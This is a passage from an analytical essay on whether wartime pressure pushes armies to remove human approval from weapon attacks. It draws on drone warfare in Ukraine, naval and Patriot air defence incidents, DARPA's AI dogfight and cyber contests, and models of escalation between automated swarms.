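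Requiring human approval also resembles the submarine rule in that both make a fighter stop and check before each attack. The enemy can make that check more dangerous, by arming merchant ships in one case and jamming radio links in the other. The ban on gas required no such check, so obeying it did not expose a soldier to more danger at any particular moment. If the submarine rule is the better guide, human approval would erode first where waiting for it gets crews killed.

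In an earlier book, *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), Legro offered a different explanation, arguing that the habits and preferences of military organisations mattered more than treaties or expected advantage in deciding which limits held in the Second World War. Germany's submarine service had built itself around attacking trade and pressed for the limits on it to be lifted. Most armies disliked gas and had prepared for it half-heartedly. On this view, the Pentagon's planned command for autonomous warfare matters for more than its budget, because its officers' careers would depend on using these weapons, and gas rarely had such powerful advocates.

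The cases also differ in how long a rival needed to follow. Britain took five months after Ypres and France ten, mostly because they had to make the chlorine. An army that already owns the drones could follow in days. That leaves a government much less time to find out whether the enemy crossed the line, as the Allies had time to do at Bari. It also shortens the lead that makes going first worthwhile, and concern about a short lead is why Britain held back its foil strips until it thought the Germans could no longer make good use of them.

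## What the war in Ukraine shows about pressure to automate

The war in Ukraine is the best current test of the three positions. Since February 2022, two large armies have fought there with enormous numbers of drones. Both jam radio links heavily, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. If war pushes armies to stop approving attacks one by one, some sign of it should have appeared there.

There was little sign of full autonomy in the first three years of the war. In March 2025 Bondar, a CSIS analyst and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield, according to Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Her CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published that month, described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. By April 2026 she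 had concluded, in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

### Two answers to jamming

The typical attack drone in this war is a small quadcopter with a camera. Its pilot watches the picture through goggles and flies the drone into the target. One radio signal carries the picture to the pilot, and another carries commands to the drone. Both signals weaken as the drone drops behind trees and buildings, and the enemy's jammers are usually near the target. Pilots therefore tend to lose control in the last few hundred metres.

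One way to avoid jamming is to do without radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the picture and the commands. Jamming has no effect on it, and the pilot can steer it or turn it away until impact. Such a drone doesn't reach even level 1.

Bondar notes that the cable adds weight, leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight. It can also snag or break. Each drone still needs a pilot, and pilots have become prime targets, according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of a New York Times investigation from August 2026.

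The other answer is terminal guidance. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis, a Ukrainian drone whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. The pilot flew it towards a moving car, selected the car on his screen, and let go of the control stick once the software had locked on. The drone then followed the car by itself. Dozens of Ukrainian units use this model.

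In its simplest form, locking on means that the software stores the part of the image the pilot has marked, searches each new frame for the closest match, and steers to keep that match in the centre. It doesn't need to identify the object. The Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, works roughly like this. Its software follows something that moves and stands out from the background, and could not tell a tank from a tractor. The makers of the Lupynis trained its software on hours of combat footage, so it also recognises vehicles and aircraft.

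In both cases a person has approved an attack on this particular object, so both are level 1. But the person may not be able to withdraw that approval. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour takes 20 seconds to cover 500 metres. If the link fails at the start of those 20 seconds and the crew then climb out to surrender, the drone carries on. A pilot controlling it through a fibre-optic cable could have turned it away.

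Russian forces first used this kind of machine vision in 2023, on the Lancet attack drone, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Manufacturers' claims about the technology need checking. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attack on fast sea drones told CSIS that a human pilot seemed to be steering the Lancet on its final approach.

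Lock-on is now a common drone feature. Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya has some basic AI, and Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 in September 2025 alone, compared with about 400 Lancets. The first Molniyas reportedly cost around $300, while a Lancet costs about $50,000. Ukraine's AI-guided drones hit far more often than purely piloted ones and take only 30 minutes to learn to fly, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

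In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Stopping development is no longer possible", 2026), an October interview, a Ukrainian developer said the use of drones with autonomy had risen tenfold in six months, citing figures from Brave1, the government's centre for defence technology. He counted navigation, detection and the final approach as elements of autonomy, so the figure is weak evidence of how many drones attack without approval.

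Jamming forced both armies to change their drones but not to give up control of them, since one of the two solutions gives the pilot more control than radio did. Terminal guidance has spread because it is light and cheap and makes the pilot's job easier.

### The contest over Shahed drones

A second cycle has taken place in the air over Ukraine's cities. Russia began importing the Shahed, an Iranian-designed flying bomb, in 2022 and was soon building its own. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) reports that their number grew from around 400 a month in mid-2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026.

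Ukraine first relied on heavy machine guns, jamming and the occasional missile against Shahed drones. In August 2025 it began using piloted interceptor drones on a large scale. One common type, the Sting, costs about $2,300. As *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (Moskalenko, 2026) explains, a radar team spots a Shahed and directs an interceptor crew to the right area. The pilot has to find the Shahed through the interceptor's camera, approach from behind, and ram it or set off a charge beside it. Cloud, fog and rain make this much harder.

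By the spring of 2026, Ukraine was stopping up to 95% of Shaheds. Interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types in May, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026). Human pilots did nearly all of this work. SkyFall, one of the main manufacturers, had trained software on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions, but by June 2026 it could point to only dozens of AI-assisted hits since the previous November, among thousands of interceptions in all (Varenikova, *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, New York Times).

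In that demonstration the software found the target, a replica Shahed, long before the pilot could see it, and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, ordered the software to follow it and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was near enough, he pressed a button to strike. He therefore made two decisions, one about the target and one about the attack.

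Other systems need an operator's input only once. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that the start-up MaXon had automated 95% of an interception. An operator picks the target and authorises the attack, then the software flies the interceptor to the Shahed, identifies it and hits it. The system can't launch by itself. MaXon's interceptor is still at level 1, because the remaining 5% includes the choice of target. The percentage measures how much of the work the software does, which is a poor guide to how much an army has delegated.

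Two other interceptors leave the pilot controlling only the drone's speed in the last stage of an interception. On the LITAVR, this stage is the final approach, according to *Defense Ministry speaks about Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor drone with homing system*. Militarnyi's *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (2026) reports that the ZIRKA detects a Shahed up to a kilometre away and waits for an operator to confirm it, after which the pilot adjusts only the closing speed.

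Staffing is the main reason to automate further. SkyFall can build 50,000 interceptors a month but finds it harder to train enough pilots, who are on duty around the clock. It is testing interceptors that would launch by themselves when radar detects an attack, and such changes could eventually let one pilot supervise several missions at once. The Octopus interceptor is already meant to go further, by attacking without human approval. The moral objection to delegating that decision is also weaker here than anywhere else in the war, because the Shahed drones being intercepted have nobody on board.

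### Faster Shaheds and the pilots' answer

In the summer of 2026 Russia turned to jet-powered Shaheds, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones* gives the Air Force spokesman's figures of 2,800 in August and more than 3,500 in September. Ukraine shot down about 40% of them in July and 60% in August.

In October 2026, Ukraine shot down 66% of Russia's jet-powered drones and 89% of the older kind, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds of all types that month, and Ukraine destroyed 4,859. These figures imply that about 1,300 of some 3,900 jet-powered drones got through, compared with about 280 of some 2,550 older ones. On 3 November, Ukraine stopped 56 of 74 jet-powered drones, or 76%, according to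 Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026).

Much of Ukraine's response to faster, jet-powered Shahed drones has relied on crewed aircraft, even though faster attacks would seem to create pressure to take people out of the decision. President Zelensky said in October that military aircraft were bringing down 55–60% of the jet-powered Shaheds and that Ukraine was building up its stock of 20-millimetre ammunition for F-16 fighters, according to Lebanon24's *زيلينسكي يكشف نسبة إسقاط المسيّرات الروسية النفاثة*.

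The need for human approval has not been the obstacle to intercepting the new drones. The Defence Ministry puts their speed at about 400 kilometres an hour, though Moskalenko writes that they can exceed 800. An interceptor flying at 450 behind a drone flying at 400 gains about 14 metres a second. If its software spots the drone a kilometre ahead, the operator has more than a minute to confirm the target. Ukraine was short of faster interceptors, and removing human approval would not help a slow interceptor catch a drone.

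Weapons that wait in a drone's path have only seconds to hit it. Ukraine has placed more than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets near Kyiv, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Their range is just over a kilometre, which a jet drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour crosses in about nine seconds. If an interceptor met the same drone head-on, a one-kilometre gap between them would close in about four seconds.

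Таралеж's *Украйна сваля руски дронове с картечници, управлявани от изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian report based on Agence France-Presse coverage, describes Ukraine's AI-controlled machine-gun turrets as working without a human operator. That would put them at level 2, alongside the automatic guns on warships. The turrets have shot down some jets, but the Air Force spokesman warned that they were not a complete solution.

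### Drones that pick their own targets

Lock-on requires a pilot to see a target and mark it, so it doesn't help if the link fails ten kilometres short of the target or the target is beyond the link's range. The army could instead give the drone coordinates, which works for a building but not for a moving truck. It could send the picture by satellite, as one version of the Molniya reportedly does through Starlink. Or it could let the software look for a target, which is level 2.

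Russia's V2U drone appears to take the last course. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-phone modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication. The design includes a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software. A drone that can't receive messages must either follow a fixed plan or pick targets itself, and Bondar thinks the V2U picks its own targets.

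Bondar's other evidence is weaker. She describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But V2Us intercepted one or two months later still had modems, so an operator may have directed that attack. Groups of six or seven also seem to fly in formation and scatter when one is shot down. She suggests they recognise one another by markings on their wings, but says she cannot confirm it.

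In the best-documented case, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, Russian operators had sent the drone to the station, and its software was to choose the exact point to hit.

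The drone was one of about six, none of which gave off radio signals. That alone proves little, because a drone on a fixed route doesn't need an antenna either. The Jetson computer isn't conclusive, since a drone can also use one to compare the ground with a stored map. The strongest evidence comes from the unencrypted computers, where Ukrainian investigators found pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the software had learned to attack, such as propane tanks. Reporters saw wreckage from two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs, but the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials.

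Bondar told the newspaper that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The incident shows less about autonomous targeting than that description suggests. The deaths occurred because the drone failed to clear an apartment building and hit a wall before reaching anything it had selected. People had already chosen to attack a petrol station, so the software only had to choose among a few objects on that site, which barely qualifies as level 2.

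Russia is still experimenting with such drones. The developer interviewed by LB.ua said in October that it was hard to call their use widespread, although Ukrainians were learning of a new Russian device every two or three weeks. He expected Russia to expand production very quickly once the technology was stable. Zaporizhzhia has put up about 390 kilometres of netting, and people there have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

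Ukraine has run similar trials. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that in 2024 his drones went to the front in a "Terminator Mode" that attacked whatever they found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Kill Russian Soldiers* (2026) reports that the trial used ten quadcopters and killed two Russian soldiers, and adds that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones sent back no video and that the company has not repeated the trial. The account of the trial relies on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in drones.

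Fedorov's statement carries more weight. He told The New York Times in July 2026 that in recent months Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died.

| System | What people decide | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone | Everything until impact | Below 1 | Ordinary use |
| Lupynis, or Molniya with lock-on | The target | 1 | Ordinary use |
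| SkyFall's AI interceptor | The target and the final strike | 1 | Demonstration and maker's figures |
| MaXon's interceptor | The target | 1 | Minister's statement |
| Octopus interceptor | When and where to launch | 2 by design | Designers' aims |
| Gun turrets near Kyiv | Where to place them and when to switch them on | Probably 2 | Press reports |
| V2U without a modem | Where to send it and what it looks for | Probably 2 | Wreckage |
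| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | The petrol station and the kinds of object | 2 | Wreckage, and officials' account of the code |
| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | The area | 2 | One manufacturer's account |
| Ukrainian drones in Crimea, 2026 | The mission and probably the types of target | 2 | Minister's statement |

### Two readings of the same war

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, sees the war much as Shanahan would. He told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses, "we've lost, right?" He argued that machines decide in microseconds while human control "takes minutes, hours and sometimes days".

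His own product doesn't support this claim. In the test, the pilot approved the target by selecting it on a screen, which took up a small part of the flight. When an attack takes hours or days, most of the delay comes from steps other than human approval, as in the earlier tank scenario.

There is better evidence that states face pressure to automate. Russia removed the modems from the V2U, and Ukraine tested autonomous attacks although its rules prohibit them. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, Ukraine's tests came several months before the first reported use of the V2U in February 2025. Work feared that a cautious state would delegate decisions to machines because its rival had, but Ukraine, the cautious state in this case, may have tried it first, for reasons unrelated to Russia's machines.

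This covers little of the fighting, which supports the other reading. Almost five years into the war, people still choose the target in nearly every attack. Bondar herself describes Russia's progress as "functional independence at the tactical edge", well short of comprehensive autonomy. Because Ukraine is fighting for its survival, it should resemble the state in the worked example that delegates first when the stakes double. It mostly hasn't, perhaps partly because it would have gained little. Piloted interceptors were already helping to stop 95% of Shaheds, and lock-on had recovered most of the hits lost to jamming.

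That reading is less reassuring because the software wasn't always good enough. Armies can't delegate to software that doesn't work, so the early years of the war are weak evidence of their restraint. Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 that a person should make the final decision. But in SkyFall's forest test, the software picked out a colleague playing a Russian soldier, locked on to him and waited for the pilot's order. Varenikova writes that human confirmation is now more an ethical limit than a technical one, although telling friend from enemy remains very difficult.

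The second reading better describes the war up to December 2026, though the first may be a better guide to where it is going. The war most clearly shows pressure to automate flying and the final approach. Machines have begun to choose targets mainly where a pilot can't keep a link to the drone, and so far largely in trials. Longer ranges would make such cases more common, while better satellite links would make them rarer.

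The war offers almost no evidence on level 3. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that it had fielded any. Even when drones fight drones, people usually control them. Militarnyi's *Vampire Bomber Drone Fends Off Attack by Four Russian Interceptor Drones* (2026) reports that the pilots of a Ukrainian bomber drone dodged four Russian interceptors that attacked together in December 2026, some of them from the direction of the sun to blind the bomber's camera.

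An AI interceptor that chases a Shahed isn't at level 3 either, because most Shaheds fly towards their coordinates without reacting to it. That could change. Russians claim that one of their reconnaissance drones, the Z-61, evaded sixteen interceptors by manoeuvring, though Defence24 suspects that the video combines footage of several drones, some of which the interceptors probably hit. If Shaheds could dodge by themselves, a pilot following one through a camera would struggle to keep up, and Ukraine would have a much stronger reason to leave the chase to software.

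## Where machines already fight faster than people can

The operator of a Ukrainian interceptor chasing a Shahed from behind can have a minute to confirm the target. A warship's crew may have only seconds once a missile comes over the horizon, and navies have let machines fire in that situation for more than forty years. Ship defence should therefore be a good test of whether speed rules out human approval.

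### What the crew sets and what the machine decides

The automatic Phalanx gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and holds 1,550, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), so it runs out after about 21 seconds of firing.

Phalanx is a last resort. Against threats further out, American aircraft carriers use software that connects the ship's radars to short-range missiles. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001), written by engineers who worked on one version, describes how the software determines when to fire. The Navy sets the criteria beforehand, in rules it calls doctrine. A rule might cover any object that flies towards the ship above a certain speed, comes within a certain range and sends no signal identifying it as friendly. When an object meets the criteria, the software chooses a weapon and can launch it.

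Much of the difficulty is in telling whether there is an object at all, since radars also pick up echoes from waves and weather. Tracking software typically waits until, say, four echoes in seven sweeps of the radar line up. Accepting fewer echoes saves time but produces more false targets, and the engineers wanted false engagements to be "many, many years" apart. They were able to accept fewer echoes by also measuring how fast each one was approaching. Two echoes that line up and show nearly the same speed are much less likely to be noise. If confidence is still too low to fire, the software waits for another echo.

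People still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they do it years before an attack, by setting a number in a specification. During the attack, they supervise by watching a screen and stopping the system if something looks wrong.

The Aegis system on American cruisers and destroyers can go from detection to launch by itself, but the US Navy normally has a person authorise the shot, and a switch with a physical key can block the launchers. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces have not used such automatic modes widely in combat.

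### How long a crew has

If heights are in metres, a ship's radar can first see a missile skimming the waves at a distance in kilometres of roughly

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height).

In the earlier example, with the radar 16 metres up and the missile at 4 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or about 25 kilometres. That gives the crew a little over 80 seconds against a missile flying at 300 metres a second. At 900 metres a second, which some supersonic missiles approach, they have about 28 seconds.

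The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship's interceptor averages 750 metres a second and must meet the missile at least 5 kilometres away. The interceptor then needs almost seven seconds to get there. If the radar sweeps once every four seconds, waiting for a second echo takes four seconds, and waiting for a fourth takes twelve.

| Time left for a decision | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
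|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar, two echoes | 56 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Ship's radar, four echoes | 48 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Radar aircraft at 3,000 metres, two echoes | 12.5 minutes | 4 minutes |

Fifty-six seconds is enough time for a crew expecting an attack to approve a shot. Twelve seconds might be enough for a single missile, but hardly for several at once. A gun with a range of only 1.5 kilometres has less than two seconds against the faster missile, which is too short for a person to decide anything.

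In the last row, lifting the radar moves the horizon out to about 234 kilometres and gives the crew minutes even against the fast missile. The carriers' software already draws on other ships' radars for a similar reason. A navy that wants to keep human approval can therefore gain some of the time it needs with better sensors, although this fails if a submarine fires from 20 kilometres away or the enemy shoots down the radar aircraft first.

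### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence battery, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where an object was unlikely to be a friendly jet. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the system since the late 1970s, says the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

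During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for this covered missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge, had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second type of challenge. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's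 crew knew little about what else was flying.

They had about a minute to decide, as long as the ship's crew has against the slower missile. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that this battery needed human approval for each shot. If so, approval added almost nothing, because the crew had little information beyond what the machine gave them.

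After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a human check before any launch, so they had crews put the launchers on standby, but they left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were still on automatic. The order took the launchers off standby, and the first available one fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, searched for the missile, and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

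The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, compared these errors with the scale of the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while about 60 batteries were operating. If every battery had detected every flight, there would have been nearly 2.5 million detections, and a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million detections would still have done so two or three times.

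Yet two of the eleven engagements by American batteries, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007) calls that rate unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Both figures can be right, because when real targets are rare and friendly aircraft are common, even a very accurate machine will be wrong about a large share of the targets it picks. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never made, and recommended giving operators more control.

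Controlling Patriot would have required better-trained crews. Army briefers, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), admitted that after twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. The Army's inquiry found Patriot "too lethal" for people with so little training. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the official procedure. He adds that later tests still produced similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

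The Air Force responded to the second shootdown by requiring its permission for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so this effectively took the batteries out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that they needed to stop. Hawley does not object to automation against a mass attack, which could overwhelm any crew.

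Scharre notes that after each shootdown in 2003, people regained control of the Patriot and stopped it. If nobody could have switched it off, it might have kept misidentifying aircraft as it did the Tornado, and every battery running the same software might have made the same mistake. People can often stop a weapon between firings even where they can't approve each shot, because stopping it requires much less speed.

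### A crew without the automatic mode

Keeping people in the decision doesn't correct bad information. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both airmen in the downed jet survived. The crew of the cruiser mistook the jets for incoming anti-ship missiles, according to RNA Media (2025).

*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) recounts that the ship's identification system and its data link with the aircraft had been failing for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had just taken over, didn't know about the identification fault, and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts despite other signs that they were friendly. According to Janes, the Navy's investigators also blamed poor joint training and the cruiser's lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged the mistake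 firmly enough.

This closely resembles the Tornado case, including the broken identification equipment. Nobody has published how often people and machines get these identifications right, so we can't conclude that people are no better at them. But an army or navy that relies on human approval has to give its people a way to find out when the machine is wrong.

### From a simulated dogfight to real aircraft

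In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a contest in simulated air combat. Eight teams had each spent less than a year training software to fly an F-16, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Software from Heron Systems, a small company, beat the other teams' programs and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

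The aircraft had only guns, and the software had advantages it wouldn't have in war. It always knew the exact position and movement of both aircraft, which never happens in combat, according to Aviation Today (2020). Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that the organisers could only partly simulate this information for Banger. The software flew within the physical limits of an F-16 but didn't follow the safety rules pilots train under, such as staying at least 500 feet from the other aircraft. Banger lasted longer each round as he dropped his habits and studied the software's, though he never hit it.

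Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* credits the software with adjustments at the "nanosecond level". A jet's control surfaces and weight make it respond far more slowly than that, so the useful advantage is probably a few tenths of a second. That still matters a lot in a gunfight, where two jets closing at 500 metres a second get 125 metres nearer in a quarter of a second. It matters much less when a missile will take most of a minute to arrive.

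DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Software first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the software flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour. Neither fired real weapons. Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off but never needed to during the dogfights. The Air Force did not say who won. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software, which suggests that simulation leaves out a lot. Frank Kendall, who had worried about rivals with fewer scruples when he was the Pentagon's weapons buyer, was by then Air Force secretary. He rode in the aircraft in May 2024 and said afterwards that he would trust such software to decide whether to fire.

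In 2025, trials moved on to long-range combat. Between 28 May and 3 June, software from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter beyond visual range against simulated opponents and then a real one. It manoeuvred the aircraft by itself and signalled when the pilot should fire. In December, an Australian MQ-28, an uncrewed jet, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile after people in another aircraft authorised the shot.

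These trials are good evidence that software can fly a fighter in combat, which in 2020 was true only in a simulator, but weaker evidence that pilots must give up the decision to shoot. A missile averaging 1,000 metres a second takes 50 seconds to travel 50 kilometres, so a pilot who spends two seconds confirming the shot adds 4% to the time before impact. Those two seconds could occasionally decide who fires first, but the delay matters far less than it would have in the gunfight Banger lost. Even in a gunfight, a person could approve the fight with a particular aircraft and leave the aiming to software.

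### Contests between computers

The clearest public example of machines fighting machines is DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a computer security contest held in August 2016. Without human help, seven computers found flaws in a shared set of programs, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals'. Machines were already faster than people at some of these tasks, but the winner, Mayhem, came last when it then entered a hacking competition against human teams.

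DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025. Its systems searched widely used software for flaws and wrote repairs, but didn't attack each other. In the final they found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. They averaged about 45 minutes per task, which is faster than human engineers but leaves plenty of time for a person to review a repair before installing it.

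An attack that is already spreading can move too fast for people to stop. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes, which left defenders no time to meet and decide what to do. In such cases, software has to cut off infected machines by itself, and the attacking software may be changing its behaviour in response.

Computer networks are a likely place for algorithm-versus-algorithm fighting to become routine, because neither side has to move any equipment. A drone still has to fly to its target, however fast its software runs, but a program can act at once and copy itself to a thousand machines. Cutting off the wrong computer also usually does less harm than shooting down the wrong aircraft, unless the computer runs a hospital or a power grid.

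### Seconds in a war that takes months

Some kinds of fighting happen too fast for human approval, but fewer than forecasts of hyperwar suggest, and in those kinds, often only one step is too fast.

| Task | Typical time to decide | Can a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun defence against a missile in its last 1.5 km | Under 5 seconds | No |
| Interceptor against several missiles, or a very fast one | Seconds each | Only with earlier warning |
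| Interceptor against one slower missile | About a minute | Yes, if the crew is ready |
| Answering a new jamming signal in flight | A second or less | No |
| Aiming in a close dogfight | Tenths of a second | Not the aiming, but the choice of opponent |
| Long-range air-to-air missile | Seconds to minutes | Usually |
| Isolating an infected computer | Seconds to minutes | Often not |
| Repairing flawed software | Minutes to days | Yes |
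| Attacking vehicles on land | Minutes to hours | Usually, unless the link fails or many targets appear at once |

When a task moves too fast for a person to approve each action, the target is usually a missile, a signal or a program, and a person can still decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic system and what it may attack. Speed also helps in the other tasks, sometimes greatly, so an army that keeps human approval there accepts a disadvantage, though its size depends on the fight.

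Winning an exchange a few seconds sooner also does little to shorten a war. A destroyer might sail for three days to reach the fighting, fire most of its missiles in two minutes, and sail for three days back to a port where it can reload. Automation may well decide whether the ship survives those two minutes, which could be reason enough to use it, but it doesn't shorten the six days at sea. Armies likewise wait for fuel, shells and replacements, and governments can spend weeks deciding whether to send them.

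Those gaps give people time to review what the machines have done, change their instructions or turn them off. Eleven days passed between the two Patriot shootdowns, long enough for commanders to change the procedure, although the change was a bad one. The gaps would shrink if a side had enough cheap drones to attack without pause. Sustaining this would depend less on how fast the drones made decisions than on how fast factories could build them and trucks could bring them to the front.

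## Whether fighting at machine speed would escalate out of control

Pauses between battles help only if, when the shooting stops, the war is still small enough to limit. In a flash war, automated systems react to each other and quickly escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. A minor incident could become a major battle before anyone in authority knew about it.

The danger of escalation could give a state good reason to keep human approval after its rival has given it up. Altmann and Sauer point out that this kind of escalation requires automated forces on both sides, so it becomes possible only when the second state delegates. In the worked example, the cautious state lost 25 by holding back alone and 15 by following its rival. It would therefore hold back if following also added more than 10 in expected harm from escalation. If it counted a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, it would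 hold back if it thought that following raised the chance of one by more than 1 percentage point.

A risk-tolerant rival can do the same calculation and may delegate first, because it expects fear of a flash war to stop the other side from following. Game theorists call this kind of contest Chicken, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

### Two swarms in a crisis

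Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms close to each other and both think war could break out. The first attack may destroy a swarm that waits, so each swarm's software has to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, by dodging or counter-attacking. It might counter-attack over a false sign, such as a glint of sunlight that it mistakes for a rocket flame, a sudden move or a malfunction. The other swarm's software would then detect a real attack and respond to it.

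The longer a crisis lasts, the more likely false alarms become. If each side's swarm software checks for an attack once a second, it will make about 2.6 million checks in thirty days. If it wrongly reports an attack in one of every million checks, each side can expect two or three false alarms. Waiting for several signs in a row, as ships' radar software does, would make false alarms much rarer, but the swarm may not have time to wait.

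The consequences of a false alarm depend on how strongly each side's software responds. Altmann and Sauer give a civilian example from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program priced the book just below the other seller's price, and the other program priced it at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and ten rounds raised them roughly tenfold, although neither seller wanted such a price.

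Weapons could follow the same arithmetic. If each side's software answers an attack with 1.2 times the force it detects, the fighting grows by 44% a round (one reply from each side) and is six times as large after five rounds. If each answers with 0.8 times the force, the fighting shrinks by more than a third a round and dies out. Richardson's equations for arms races have a similar threshold between growth and decline. If one side answers with 1.2 and the other with 0.8, the fighting still shrinks, by 4% a round. A state can dampen an exchange by itself, though it is hit harder than it hits back. It can't know beforehand how much restraint it needs, because enemies don't test their software against each other before a war.

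Unlike a price on a website, a battle between swarms also has physical limits. Drones run out of power and ammunition, and they can only hit targets within range. If two swarms destroyed each other over empty sea, both governments would lose machines but still have to decide whether to go to war.

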